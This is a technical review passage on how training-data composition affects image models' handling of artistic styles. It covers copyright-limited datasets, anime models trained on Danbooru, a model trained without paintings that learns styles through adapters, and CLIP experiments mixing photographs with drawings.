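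### Which periods and styles copyright keeps out

In many countries copyright lasts for 70 years after the artist's death, which fits the 1954 cut-off in a dataset from 2024. Under that rule, Van Gogh's paintings are free to use because he died in 1890, but Picasso died in 1973, so his remain under copyright until 2044. American rules for older works differ, but they also keep most art from recent decades under copyright. A collection of out-of-copyright images will therefore have plenty of Impressionism, very little pop art, and almost no commercial illustration from the past fifty years.

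*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) gives some idea of how much this removes. It took images by 100 artists from LAION, and 38.7% of those images came from the 45 artists whose work was not in the public domain. It counted work as public domain only 95 years after the artist's death, so the usual cut-off of 70 years would exclude fewer artists. The 100 selected artists may also not be typical of LAION as a whole.

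Copyright protects particular pictures, not styles, so anyone can paint a new picture in a pop-art style and release it under CC0, and a single illustrator could contribute hundreds. But such contributions are rare compared with the old works that enter the public domain automatically. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that digitised public-domain material over-represents Western countries, so an old artistic tradition from elsewhere can be free to use but still scarce.

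Subject and style also become entangled. The recent pictures in an open collection are largely photographs, which people release freely, while the paintings are mostly old. The training data will therefore contain many watercolours of rivers and many photographs of modern streets, but few watercolours of modern streets. When someone asks for a laptop in watercolour, the model has to combine a subject and a style that rarely or never appeared together in training. It may succeed, since image models often manage new combinations. If it fails because of entanglement, for example by putting an old-fashioned writing desk under the laptop, adding more old watercolours won't help. Spawning's interviewer asked whether Public Diffusion would be able to draw a modern city or neon lights, but the creators talked about image quality, fine-tuning and corgis, and reported no test of such prompts.

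Padgett does not see the lack of modern styles as a weakness. He wants artists to train the model further on their own pictures, and prefers that no one else's modern style appear in the results. Meyer expects that the model can learn anime this way, although the company still had to test this when he spoke.

### Photographs first, anime later

A Japanese project tried something close to Meyer's suggestion. Mizutani, Matano and colleagues (*oboro*, 2025) wanted an image model that anime studios could use without worrying about unlicensed training data. They trained the image network from scratch on Megalith-10M, about 10 million Flickr photographs with no copyright restrictions, after removing duplicates and the roughly 20% of images that an aesthetic predictor scored lowest. The text encoder and the autoencoder came from existing models. They planned for each studio to add its own drawings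 in a second round of training.

This approach assumes that a model can learn edges, light and objects from photographs and pick up a drawing style afterwards. On FID, the photographic model scored 22.7, between Stable Diffusion 1.5 (19.6) and Stable Diffusion XL (24.3), and its CLIP score equalled theirs. On GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear with the right properties, it scored 30%, against 42% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 54% for Stable Diffusion XL. None of these tests covers style. Mizutani and colleagues report that the model draws people badly, and that the make-up of its dataset prevents it from producing fantasy scenes and certain illustration styles.

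Mizutani and colleagues then trained an anime version on illustrations with verified licences. People preferred its pictures to those of Stable Diffusion XL 88% of the time. This is weak evidence for starting with photographs, because their model was tuned for anime and Stable Diffusion XL was not. A better test would train Stable Diffusion XL on the same illustrations and compare how much each model learned from them. They don't give the number of illustrations and have not released the anime version, so outsiders cannot check whether it learned several kinds of drawing or just one.

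### Illustrious and the anime image boards

Developers of most anime models start from a general model and train it on Danbooru, a website where volunteers collect anime pictures and tag each one by characters, clothing, pose and artist. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-documented example, the model of the same name from the company Onoma AI. Its developers started from Stable Diffusion XL and tuned it heavily, adjusting both the image network and the text encoders.

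The first version trained on 7.5 million images for 20 passes, a total of 150 million training examples, nearly all of them anime. Later versions used 10, 12 and 20 million images. The largest figure exceeds the number of pictures on Danbooru. Park and colleagues put the site's dataset at over 8 million, and *AnimeAdapter* (2026), which uses a newer copy, counts about 9.1 million records. Part of the difference comes from computer-generated pictures that Park and colleagues added, but they don't break the 20 million down by source.

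Danbooru's images are spread very unevenly across its tags. The site has many more female characters than male ones, and Park and colleagues found that the first version of the model had trouble with the prompt "1boy, doctor", partly because "doctor" can mean either the profession or a particular character. They fixed this in later versions by removing unfocused tags and adding generated images. The model also drew common things such as swords and stained glass accurately, but struggled with "covering wound with left hand", for which it had too few examples. These examples concern content, but the model probably has similar trouble with styles that are rare on the site. Park and colleagues publish no counts for tags that name a medium or a technique.

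Filtering can narrow the material further. *AnimeAdapter* keeps only about 4.5 million of the 9.1 million records, after dropping sexual content and pictures that don't center on one subject. That suits a tool for drawing consistent characters, but it removes crowds and many landscapes. Park and colleagues instead kept comics and crude drawings that other developers usually discard. They show that Illustrious can produce a picture that looks like a Microsoft Paint doodle, and argue that a broader set of drawings made this possible without lowering the general quality. The evidence is a few sample images, but the idea is plausible. Spawning, by contrast, discarded half of its images by aesthetic score.

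Two kinds of added tag affect the model's default style. One kind marks quality, based on each picture's score on Danbooru, with "masterpiece" for roughly the top 8%. Users commonly put this word in their prompts, which pulls the results towards what the site's visitors like. The other kind marks the period, with one tag, "oldest", for everything up to about 2017 and four tags for the years since. Someone who wants the look of the 1990s has to ask for it in other words, and Park and colleagues show one picture for which that worked.

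### What the anime tests leave out

Park and colleagues compared Illustrious with other models mainly through people's votes and a computed measure of whether a character looks right. They report that it outperforms widely used models for illustration. They also show it keeping the features of two named characters separate in one picture, which image models often fail to do. These strengths help people draw existing characters, and probably depend on Danbooru's detailed tags as much as on its pictures.

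The votes feed into an Elo rating, a system from chess in which the expected share of wins against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R) / 400))

where R is a model's rating. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons has a lead of about 70 points. Suppose it then becomes so bad at one style that it loses every comparison in it, and that 1% of the prompts ask for that style. Its share of wins falls to 59.4%, and its lead to 66 points. A complete failure in one style costs about four points, which would be easy to miss in a survey of ordinary size.

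The limitations that Park and colleagues list are mostly about control. The text encoder is unreliable with details of characters, tags describe the positions of several people poorly, and the model has difficulty writing legible text in a picture. They don't list or test for any limitations with photographs, backgrounds or drawing traditions other than anime. The makers of at least one newer anime model warn that it handles realism badly, which they say is intentional.

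Illustrious started from Stable Diffusion XL, so it may have kept some ability to produce photographs, oil paintings and woodcuts. It may also have lost much of that ability through catastrophic forgetting, in which further training on one kind of picture can overwrite what a network learned from others. Both models are available to download, so anyone could test this by giving them the same prompts for woodcuts, ink paintings and photographs, with several wordings for each. If Stable Diffusion XL succeeded where Illustrious failed, the cause would be the anime training rather than a gap in Stable Diffusion XL's training data.

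## Blank Canvas Diffusion, a model trained without paintings

Mizutani and colleagues trained their model on photographs first and added drawings afterwards. In *Art-Free Generative Models*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested a stricter version of this idea. They trained a text-to-image model on photographs, kept art out of every part of it as far as they could, and then taught it the styles of 17 artists using 9 to 50 pictures per artist. *Opt-In Art*, the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, calls the model Blank Canvas Diffusion.

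The model learned the styles fairly well. People usually preferred its imitations to those Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name, even though Stable Diffusion had trained on a great deal of art. But a method that borrows a style from one reference picture without any training, which works well on Stable Diffusion, worked badly on this model. It therefore seems that a model can learn a particular style from examples without having seen art in pretraining, but that seeing art is very useful for picking up styles without further training.

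### Two earlier attempts

*Text-Guided Synthesis of Artistic Images with Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and Ommer, 2022) describes a model that retrieved artworks when it generated images. The researchers trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, mostly photographs. For each training image, the program looked up the four most similar pictures in a separate database and gave the network their CLIP vectors as additional input. After training, the researchers replaced that database with WikiArt, a collection of fine art. The program then retrieved artworks for each prompt, and the network produced pictures that looked like artworks, although its weights had not changed.

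The evidence for this is a set of sample images. Rombach and colleagues also measured how well images matched a requested style, and retrieval almost always did better than adding "in the style of" to the prompt, but that test used a larger model trained on 100 million LAION images, which presumably included plenty of art. The ImageNet model also relied on CLIP, which had learned from captioned images of all kinds, so CLIP's vectors already contained information about how paintings look. The experiment suggests that a network trained mostly on photographs can render a painterly look if another network supplies information about that look.

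Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, excluded art more thoroughly by training on photographs they had taken themselves. Their network has a simulated paintbrush. It looks at a photograph s and outputs a set of brush strokes A(s), which a fixed program M turns into a painting. A second network, D, tries to reconstruct the photograph from the painting. Training minimises

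d₁(D(M(A(s))), s) + β · d₂(M(A(s)), s)

where d₁ and d₂ measure the difference between two images. The first term rewards a painting that keeps enough information to recover the scene. The second keeps the painting itself close to the photograph, and without it the network swapped light and dark about half the time. The limited number of strokes stops the network from copying the photograph dot by dot, so it has to simplify. To vary the results, Abrahamsen and Yao also gave the photograph the textures of another photograph before painting it.

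Much of the painted look comes from the brush program. The method can invent a style but can't produce a specific one on request. To make a woodcut, it would need either a simulated cutting tool or some examples of woodcuts. Ren and colleagues tested whether examples are enough.

### Removing the art

Ren and colleagues started from SA-1B, a collection of photographs intended for training software to outline objects, with captions written by an AI model. A member of the team looked through 10,000 of the photographs and found art in 315, including 120 with sculptures, 71 with stamps and 36 with paintings.

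The researchers filtered the collection in two stages. They first searched the captions for several dozen words such as "painting", "sketch", "mosaic" and "baroque", and dropped every image whose caption contained one, which removed 4.7% of the collection. Then they used CLIP to score how well each remaining image matched a list of art terms. For each term, they sorted a sample by score, found the score below which art no longer appeared, and removed every image above it. This removed another 16.7%. The threshold for "painting" was strict enough to exclude a photograph of a man working on a painting. About 9.12 million images remained, of which they used 9.11 million for training and kept 9,140 for testing.

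The other parts of the model could also have brought in knowledge of art. Blank Canvas Diffusion follows the design of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Ren and colleagues trained a new autoencoder rather than reuse that model's, which would have been easier. They trained it on 219,439 images, about half from their own collection and half from a filtered version of MS COCO.

Blank Canvas Diffusion replaced the CLIP text encoder with BERT, a language model trained only on text. The numbers that CLIP produces for "Van Gogh" may reflect how his paintings look. BERT may have learned that Van Gogh painted sunflowers, but it has never processed an image. CommonCanvas, by contrast, kept a CLIP encoder. Blank Canvas Diffusion did use CLIP to filter its training images, but the filter only removed pictures and passed nothing about them to the model.

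*Opt-In Art* reports that training the model took 11,432 hours of processor time, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its FID was better than Stable Diffusion's on the photographs kept for testing (12.12 against 17.74) but much worse on MS COCO (23.60 against 12.54). Ren and colleagues blame the worse result on the blurred faces and number plates in SA-1B, its unusually long captions, and the shorter training.

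### How much art remained

After filtering, the team inspected another 10,000 images and found art in 71 of them, or about 0.7%. If that rate holds for the whole set, roughly 65,000 of the training images contain some art. That is a large number for a model once called "art-free", but far below the estimate by Ren and colleagues of at least 191 million for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most of the art was three-dimensional, with sculptures in 38 of the 71 images and installations in 12. Another 12 had logos, and three had drawings.

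The sample of 10,000 images contained no paintings, but the full set could still have some. If a share p of all the images had paintings, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so at 95% confidence the full set could contain up to about 2,700 images with paintings. The three drawings in the sample suggest that the full set has about 2,700 images with drawings, with a plausible range from 600 to 8,000. These figures depend on one person recognising every artwork among thousands of photographs.

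The autoencoder's training data probably included some paintings. Ren and colleagues found three in a sample of 5,000 filtered MS COCO images, which suggests about 70 among the 115,294 they used. The autoencoder is unlikely to have learned much about paint from 70 pictures among more than 200,000.

The few thousand drawings are a more serious concern. The caption filter removed the word "drawing", so the network could not have learned to produce one on request, but it might have learned something about how pen lines look, and a later adapter could build on that. Checks on the finished model are therefore important. When Ren and colleagues asked it for famous artworks by name, it produced unrelated images with no visible artistic style, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced the works. BERT and those captions made this result almost certain, and it shows only that the model does not connect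 the names with pictures.

They got better evidence from textual inversion, which leaves the network unchanged and searches for a new "word" (a list of numbers) that makes it reproduce some example pictures. If the network can already draw in a style, the search may find a way to produce it even when no real word does. Given Van Gogh paintings as examples, textual inversion worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed on Blank Canvas Diffusion. However, this is only one artist, and textual inversion can fail for other reasons. *Specialist Diffusion* (2023) shows it failing on "flat design" in ordinary Stable Diffusion, which had presumably been trained on plenty of flat graphics.

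It is close to accurate to describe the model as "trained without paintings", but its training data still included some art. The model and the filtered dataset are public on the *Art-Free Generative Models* page of the AI platform Hugging Face, so others could search more thoroughly for the remaining art.

### Teaching it a style

To teach the model a style, Ren and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on a small set of an artist's works. Each picture had two captions. One, C, described only the content, for example "people walking along a riverside path". The other, C*, added "in the style of V* art", where V* stood for a meaningless new word. The training program mixed noise ε into the picture to give x_t, as in ordinary diffusion training, and then calculated two losses. The style loss is

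L_style = ‖ε_adapted(x_t, C*, t) − ε‖²

where t is the noise level and ε_adapted is the guess of the network with its adapter. It is the usual training loss with the new word in the caption, so the network learns that V* goes with pictures like these. The content loss is

L_content = ‖ε_adapted(x_t, C, t) − ε_original(x_t, C, t)‖²

and it compares the adapted network with the original one. When the caption leaves out V*, the adapted network should guess exactly what it would have guessed before, even though the picture under the noise is a painting. The adapter therefore has to tie the style to the new word. Training minimises L_style + λ · L_content, with λ = 50.

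Adding the content loss raised the score on CSD, the measure of style similarity, from 0.14 to 0.29, even though this loss constrains the network. One likely reason is guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the guesses with and without the prompt. If the adapter makes everything look painted, both guesses contain the style and there is little difference to exaggerate.

*AI-Experiment* (2026), an art project that tuned Stable Diffusion on an artist's images, ran into a related problem. With the standard loss for preserving a model's earlier abilities, the results didn't take on the artist's style. Removing that loss fixed this, but the model then stopped following prompts. The training pictures had no captions, so the model had no separate word to attach the style to.

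The adapter is also very small. Its two thin matrices have a width of one, so it would add only 6,000 numbers to the matrix of nine million weights in the earlier example. A width of 64 gave a lower style score (0.21 against 0.29). The adapter worked better when Ren and colleagues added it only to the last part of the network, which they consider more important for style, than when they added it throughout. Such a small change can produce something like a Monet, which suggests that the network had already learned most of what it needed from photographs, such as how to place edges and patches of colour.

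### What the tests found

The 17 artists range from Corot, Monet and Van Gogh to Pollock, Lichtenstein and Hokusai. Ren and colleagues selected an average of about 22 works for each, picking ones with similar colours, brushwork and subjects. They then generated pictures from 500 captions and measured how similar these were to the artist's works. They also showed people three pictures by an artist and two generated ones, and asked which of the two matched the style better. After they excluded people who answered too fast or failed a simple check, 42 raters and 2,242 answers remained.

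When the models generated pictures from text alone, Blank Canvas Diffusion with an adapter averaged a style score of 0.34, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. Raters preferred the style of the Blank Canvas pictures 76.2% of the time, but those pictures matched their prompts somewhat less well, with a CLIP score of 0.21 compared with 0.26 for Stable Diffusion.

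This is good evidence that a model can learn a missing style from a few examples, but weaker evidence that the photograph-only model is as good as one trained on art, because prompting Stable Diffusion with an artist's name is a fairly weak baseline. The name "Picasso" covers a long career and many styles, so Stable Diffusion may produce a different style from the one the tester has in mind. The adapter was trained on a consistent selection, and the style score measures similarity to that same selection.

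A fairer comparison gives both models an adapter trained on the same examples. Ren and colleagues had raters make this comparison only for stylization, in which the program adds a lot of noise to an existing picture and then removes it in the new style. Raters chose the Blank Canvas version 52.6% of the time. If the answers were divided evenly among the dozen or so comparisons in the study, each comparison had fewer than 200 answers, for a margin of error of about seven points. The result is therefore a tie, as one would expect if a model can learn a style from general visual knowledge plus a few examples.

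Both models could still be imitating the artists badly. Somepalli and colleagues suggest that a style score below 0.5 means an artist's style is absent and that one above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence. A score of 0.34 fails by that standard, but the cut-offs may not apply here because the scores were calculated differently. Somepalli and colleagues compared each picture with a single average of the artist's works, while Ren and colleagues compared it with each work separately and averaged the scores. If Somepalli and colleagues scaled their average to unit length, Ren and colleagues' method gives lower scores. For 22 works with a typical similarity of 0.5 to one another, 0.34 would correspond to about 0.47 on Somepalli and colleagues' scale, which is still below the 0.5 cut-off.

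Raters could also usually tell the imitations from real works. When a generated picture was paired with a real work by the artist, they chose the adapter's picture 17.5% of the time and Stable Diffusion's 11.1% of the time. Ren and colleagues conclude that people often mistook generated images for real art, but raters chose the real work more than four times out of five.

The painter Alan Kenny let the team train an adapter on 11 of his works. He recognised his own gradations of colour and shape in the results and thought people who knew his work would too, but said that "compositionally, it is weak". Ren and colleagues left the early layers out of the adapter because those layers handle the global aspects of an image. Composition is one of those aspects, so this choice may partly explain the weakness.

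### StyleAligned and the advantage of having seen art

The strongest evidence for the value of art in pretraining comes from StyleAligned, a method that Hertz, Voynov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Style Aligned Image Generation via Shared Attention*. It copies the style of a reference picture without training anything. It relies on self-attention, the step in which a network updates each patch of a picture using information from the other patches. Every patch has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The network compares the patch's query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

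softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. StyleAligned adds the reference picture's keys and values to those of the new picture, so a patch of the new picture can take its colour and texture from a patch of the reference.

On its own this had too little effect, probably because the patches paid little attention to the reference. Hertz and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the new picture's queries and keys to give them the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the reference's:

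AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

where x comes from the new picture and y from the reference. If the reference is an existing painting, they first run the diffusion process in reverse to find the noise from which the model would have generated it.

StyleAligned with Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a style score of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for Blank Canvas Diffusion with its adapter. Raters chose the adapter's pictures 31.5% of the time in this comparison and 34.8% of the time in the stylization test. When StyleAligned was used with Blank Canvas Diffusion instead, it scored 0.22, and raters preferred the adapter about two-thirds of the time.

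The 31.5% result compares two different models using two different methods, so it does not isolate the effect of having seen art. StyleAligned may simply be the better method. When Hertz and colleagues compared it with two kinds of trained adapter on Stable Diffusion XL, people preferred StyleAligned 61% and 67% of the time, although those adapters had only one training picture each. It is more informative to compare the same method on both models. *Opt-In Art* does this for five artists (Derain, Miró, Klimt, Picasso and Lichtenstein) and includes StyleID, another method that needs no training:

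| Method | Style score on Blank Canvas Diffusion | Style score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Both training-free methods lose more than half their score on the photograph-only model. Ren and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that these methods depend on what a model has already learned about art. StyleAligned can only transfer features that the network extracts from the reference picture. A network trained on many paintings may represent brushwork as a property of the whole image, while one trained only on photographs may represent the same strokes as strange foliage.

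But Stable Diffusion 1.4 also had far more training images, longer training and a different text encoder, and some of its advantage could come from those. To separate the causes, somebody would have to train a model of the same design on the same number of images, a large share of them art.

The adapter's low score on Stable Diffusion is harder to explain, because a model trained on millions of artworks should not be worse at learning from a few more. Ren and colleagues tested the adapter's width and the weight of the content loss on Blank Canvas Diffusion, so these settings may suit Stable Diffusion less well. If so, the tie between the two adapters makes the photograph-only model look better than it should. The raters' near-even split also suggests that the gap in style scores exaggerates the real difference.

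A studio that wants one missing style, and has a couple of dozen good examples, can train an adapter for it even if the base model was trained on almost no art. Someone who wants to try fifty styles in an afternoon would need fifty sets of examples and fifty adapters with that base model, and is much better off with a model trained on art. StyleAligned was designed for older networks, but *AlignedGen* (2025) adapts the idea to the transformers that many newer image models use.

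Ren and colleagues report averages over all the artists, so it is unclear whether some kinds of style are harder to learn from a photographic base. Corot's landscapes are much closer to photographs than Pollock's drips or Hokusai's prints are. The samples include all three artists, but there are too few to show how often the adapter fails.

### Which training images the styles came from

Ren and colleagues also tried to trace the generated pictures back to the training images that had influenced them most. They used a method from *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023). Wang's team tuned a model on known pictures, so they knew what had influenced the new images it generated. They then refined a measure of similarity by adjusting image features, such as CLIP's, until the known pictures ranked high among all the training images.

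For a buffet table in the style of Picasso, the five highest-ranked images were all from the small set of Picassos, even though the method was choosing among a few dozen artworks and nine million photographs. For a beach bar in the style of Matisse and a modern house in the style of Lichtenstein, all five were photographs. *Opt-In Art* takes this as a sign that natural images may already contain the foundations of visual style.

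That may be true, but these rankings are poor evidence for it. A picture of a house with a swimming pool resembles photographs of houses with swimming pools, whatever style it is in, so the method may be matching the subject rather than the style. *Opt-In Art* acknowledges that the method is an approximation, and argues that nothing more precise was available for so many images. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, have since developed a fast method that approximates the results of a slower, more direct one, and used it on Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION.

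*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) proposes the stricter standard that a reliable method should correctly predict what would happen without the images it identifies. The Matisse adapter would not exist without the Matisse paintings, and the checks on the base model suggest that it could not have produced the style by itself. The picture's style therefore depended on those paintings, even though none of them ranked among the top five.

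## CLIP models trained on controlled mixtures of photographs and drawings

The surest way to learn what a group of training images contributes is to train one model with them and another without them, keeping everything else the same. Ren and colleagues trained a generator without art but had no matching generator trained with art. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for CLIP. The CLIP models recognised far more drawings and paintings when their training set included some, with the total number of images unchanged.

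CLIP recognises pictures but cannot draw them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about image generators. But it used tens of millions of images and controlled the mix of styles, which the comparisons of finished generators did not.

### Distribution shift and domain contamination

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images in a model's training set and the images people later give it. A model that learned to recognize dogs from photographs faces this shift when given a sketch of a dog. Researchers call a group of images that share a style or source a domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat photographs as one domain and renditions (drawings, paintings, prints and graphics) as another.

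Before CLIP, most image-recognition models were trained on ImageNet, which is almost entirely photographs. They did much worse on drawings of the same objects, partly because they relied on textures, such as a dog's fur, that line drawings don't show. CLIP did far better on these drawings, and many researchers concluded that it could recognize objects in styles that weren't in its training data.

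CLIP learns from batches of captioned images. In this study each batch had 16,384 of them, and training moved each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other 16,383. To identify the object in a new picture, the program writes a caption for every possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the one whose vector is closest to the picture's:

answer = the object c with the highest cos(picture, caption for c)

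This method needs no special training for the test, but CLIP's training set may still include many drawings because its images come from all over the web. This would be domain contamination, in which the training set contains images from a domain that is meant to be new to the model in the test. It differs from sample contamination, in which the training set contains copies of the test images.

Several of the same researchers had looked for sample contamination in 2023 by removing near-copies of test images from CLIP's training set. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images still recognised drawings well. But this filter removed only the sketches that closely matched a test image, and at least 6.4% of those remaining images were still renditions.

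### Sorting LAION by hand and by machine

Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from a version of LAION without near-duplicates, which has just under 200 million images. One of them labelled 19,000 random images by hand, at 750 to 1,000 an hour, judging mainly by texture. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, even if they were blurry or high-quality computer renders, and pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A third label, "ambiguous", covered collages, pictures that were mostly text, and cases such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand. Two other team members relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

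The team then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labels and chose one to find photographs and another to find renditions. They set both strictly enough that 98% of the images each one accepted in a validation set were classified correctly. At that strictness, the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions. The team also tried CSD, the style measure, but at the same strictness it found only 26% of each. It found none of the simple doodles in one of the test sets, which is another reason to doubt its scores outside fine art.

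The sorting produced two datasets, LAION-Natural with about 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million renditions. The other 127 million images went into neither.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up 7.9% of unfiltered LAION on the strict setting and 13.9% on a looser one. For comparison, they make up 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training images. The LAION figures are probably too low. The strict setting misses about two-thirds of the renditions, and correcting for that gives roughly

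7.9% × 0.98 / 0.35 ≈ 22%

The hand labels support this, since 4,978 of the 19,000 images, or 26%, were renditions. If the sample was random, as the paper says, a better guess is that renditions make up between a fifth and a quarter of LAION. They include clip art, cartoons and stylised book covers, so the share of fine art is much smaller.

The tests needed cleaning too. In a set of supposed paintings, 101 of the 1,000 images the team checked were photographs. A model trained only on photographs could get those right even if it failed on every actual painting.

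### Photographs alone were not enough

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of about 57 million images. They tested each model on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions, after cleaning all of them:

| Training images | Photographs recognised | Renditions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
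| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random images from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The number of images did not change, so the gain must have come from the kind of images. The photograph-only model scored 22.0% on renditions in the original, uncleaned tests, which make the gap look smaller than it is.

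The researchers also tested whether training on more photographs would close the gap. They trained models on 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million photographs and compared each with a model trained on the same number of random LAION images. On most of the rendition tests, the photograph-only model was about 40% as accurate as the LAION model at every size. This is good evidence against the idea that CLIP handles drawings well simply because its training set is so big.

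The swap may have changed more than the style, because renditions on the web probably show different objects from photographs and have different captions. The team did not control for this. But if the renditions simply included more of the tested objects, accuracy on photographs of those objects should also have risen, and it fell slightly. Different objects are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

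The model trained on random LAION images recognised renditions almost as well as the one trained on 13 million renditions, even though the paper estimates that the random set contains only 4.5 to 8 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous images helped. Another possible reason is that the classifiers missed many renditions. If the hand labels are representative, the random set contains about 15 million.

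The photograph-only model still learned something about drawings. It was right 17.8% of the time, whereas guessing would be right less than 1% of the time because most of the tests had hundreds of possible answers. The 17.8% may slightly overstate what photographs can teach, because even a 2% error rate would leave more than a million images that aren't photographs in LAION-Natural.

### How many drawings to add

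In a further experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the size of the training set constant and varied the ratio of renditions to photographs. They gave the two kinds of test equal weight and looked for the largest value of

√(P² + R²)

where P is the accuracy on photographs and R the accuracy on renditions.

In the paper's text, the best ratio of renditions to photographs is between 1:3 and 1:1, but in a figure caption it is between 1:1 and 3:1. The most likely explanation is that the caption gives the ratio as photographs to renditions, since three photographs to one rendition is the same as the text's 1:3.

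The scores for 57 million images fit the text but do not settle the matter. The combined score is 43.5 for photographs alone, 56.4 with 13 million renditions (a ratio of renditions to photographs of about 1:3.4) and 57.1 with 16 million (about 1:2.6), so adding renditions was still helping at 1:2.6. The team could not raise the ratio much further at this size because they had run out of renditions. A 3:1 mixture could contain at most about 21 million images, so the caption's range would also be hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the best ratio was the same at every size they tried.

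The team also added renditions to fixed collections of photographs, so that the total grew. Models with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. CLIP evidently learns features from photographs that are also useful for drawings, which supports the idea that a model can learn a style partly from general visual knowledge. But a small number of renditions raised accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of extra photographs did. A developer with few drawings can therefore partly compensate with more photographs, but still needs some drawings.

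### Does one style help with another?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues put all drawings, paintings and graphics in one group, so their experiment does not show whether a model that has seen paintings can handle sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They used DomainNet, which shows 345 kinds of object in photographs and five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles called quickdraw.

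They set aside 15 kinds of object for testing, including lions, pizzas, saxophones and traffic lights. For each style, they trained CLIP in four ways:

- on photographs of all the objects and almost nothing else;
- on photographs and the four other styles, without the style being tested;
- on photographs and the tested style, but without the 15 test objects in that style;
- on photographs, the four other styles and the tested style, again without the 15 test objects in that style.

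In every case the model had seen photographs of lions but no sketches of lions, for example. Kempf and colleagues kept the training sets for each tested style at about the same size, and added a fifth set-up that included the test objects in the tested style, to show what was achievable. The scores are percentages of pictures recognised, averaged over three runs:

| Training images | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
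|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs, other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs, part of the tested style | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photographs, other styles, part of the tested style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| The same, with the test objects included | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on other styles made models much more accurate on sketches and clip art. A model that had never trained on DomainNet's sketches classified 30.1% of them correctly if its training data included the four other styles, against 19.5% if it included only photographs. Sketches gained most from clip art and paintings, and clip art gained most from sketches. Infographics and quickdraw helped little with either, and sometimes slightly lowered accuracy.

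Training on the other styles did not improve CLIP's performance on paintings, perhaps because paintings often contain nearly as much detail as photographs, so CLIP already learns from photographs most of what it can learn about paintings without seeing any. A broad training set therefore helps with some styles more than others, and the number of styles in it is a poor guide to how well a model will handle a new style.

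Even where variety helped, it did not replace examples of the test objects in the style being tested. Accuracy on sketches rose from 28.1% to 44.3% when the training set included sketches of the 15 test objects. Kempf and colleagues added such pictures in steps, from 5% of them to all of them, and accuracy rose roughly linearly for most styles. A few examples were not enough, unlike in the adapter experiments, where a couple of dozen pictures could teach an artist's style to an already trained generator.

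### When some sketches do not help

Seeing sketches of 330 objects did not make a model better at recognising sketches of 15 others. Adding part of the tested style to photographs left accuracy on sketches about the same (19.2% against 19.5%) and lowered it on clip art. Adding it to the broader mixture changed little, except that accuracy on quickdraw fell.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a shortcut. Every sketch in training showed one of the 330 objects, so the models could treat the sketch style as evidence that the answer was one of those 330. When the test showed a sketch of a lion, which was not among them, and offered all 345 names, the shortcut would favour the wrong names.

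To test this, the researchers replaced the sketches of the 330 objects with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 test objects rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with photographs alone, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with the broader mixture. The new sketches came from a different collection, which could have affected accuracy. But when they kept the new sketches in the training set and gradually removed those of the 330 objects, accuracy rose fairly steadily, as expected if the shortcut were the cause.

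The results were similar with other network designs and with a different training loss, although some of the gains were much smaller. The researchers report one exception, CC12M, a larger collection of captioned web images that already contains many sketches and a lot of clip art. With CC12M as the base and all the other styles included, adding part of the tested style helped slightly. Without the other styles, adding part of the tested style lowered accuracy on sketches from 48.3% to 41.7%.

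The shortcut depends on the test offering a list of names, which a generator doesn't have. But a generator could learn the same association in the other direction. If all the woodcuts in its training data show ships and saints, it may learn to associate the word "woodcut" with those subjects as well as the style, which is entanglement. A developer adding a new style should therefore look for pictures of many different subjects, not just more pictures.

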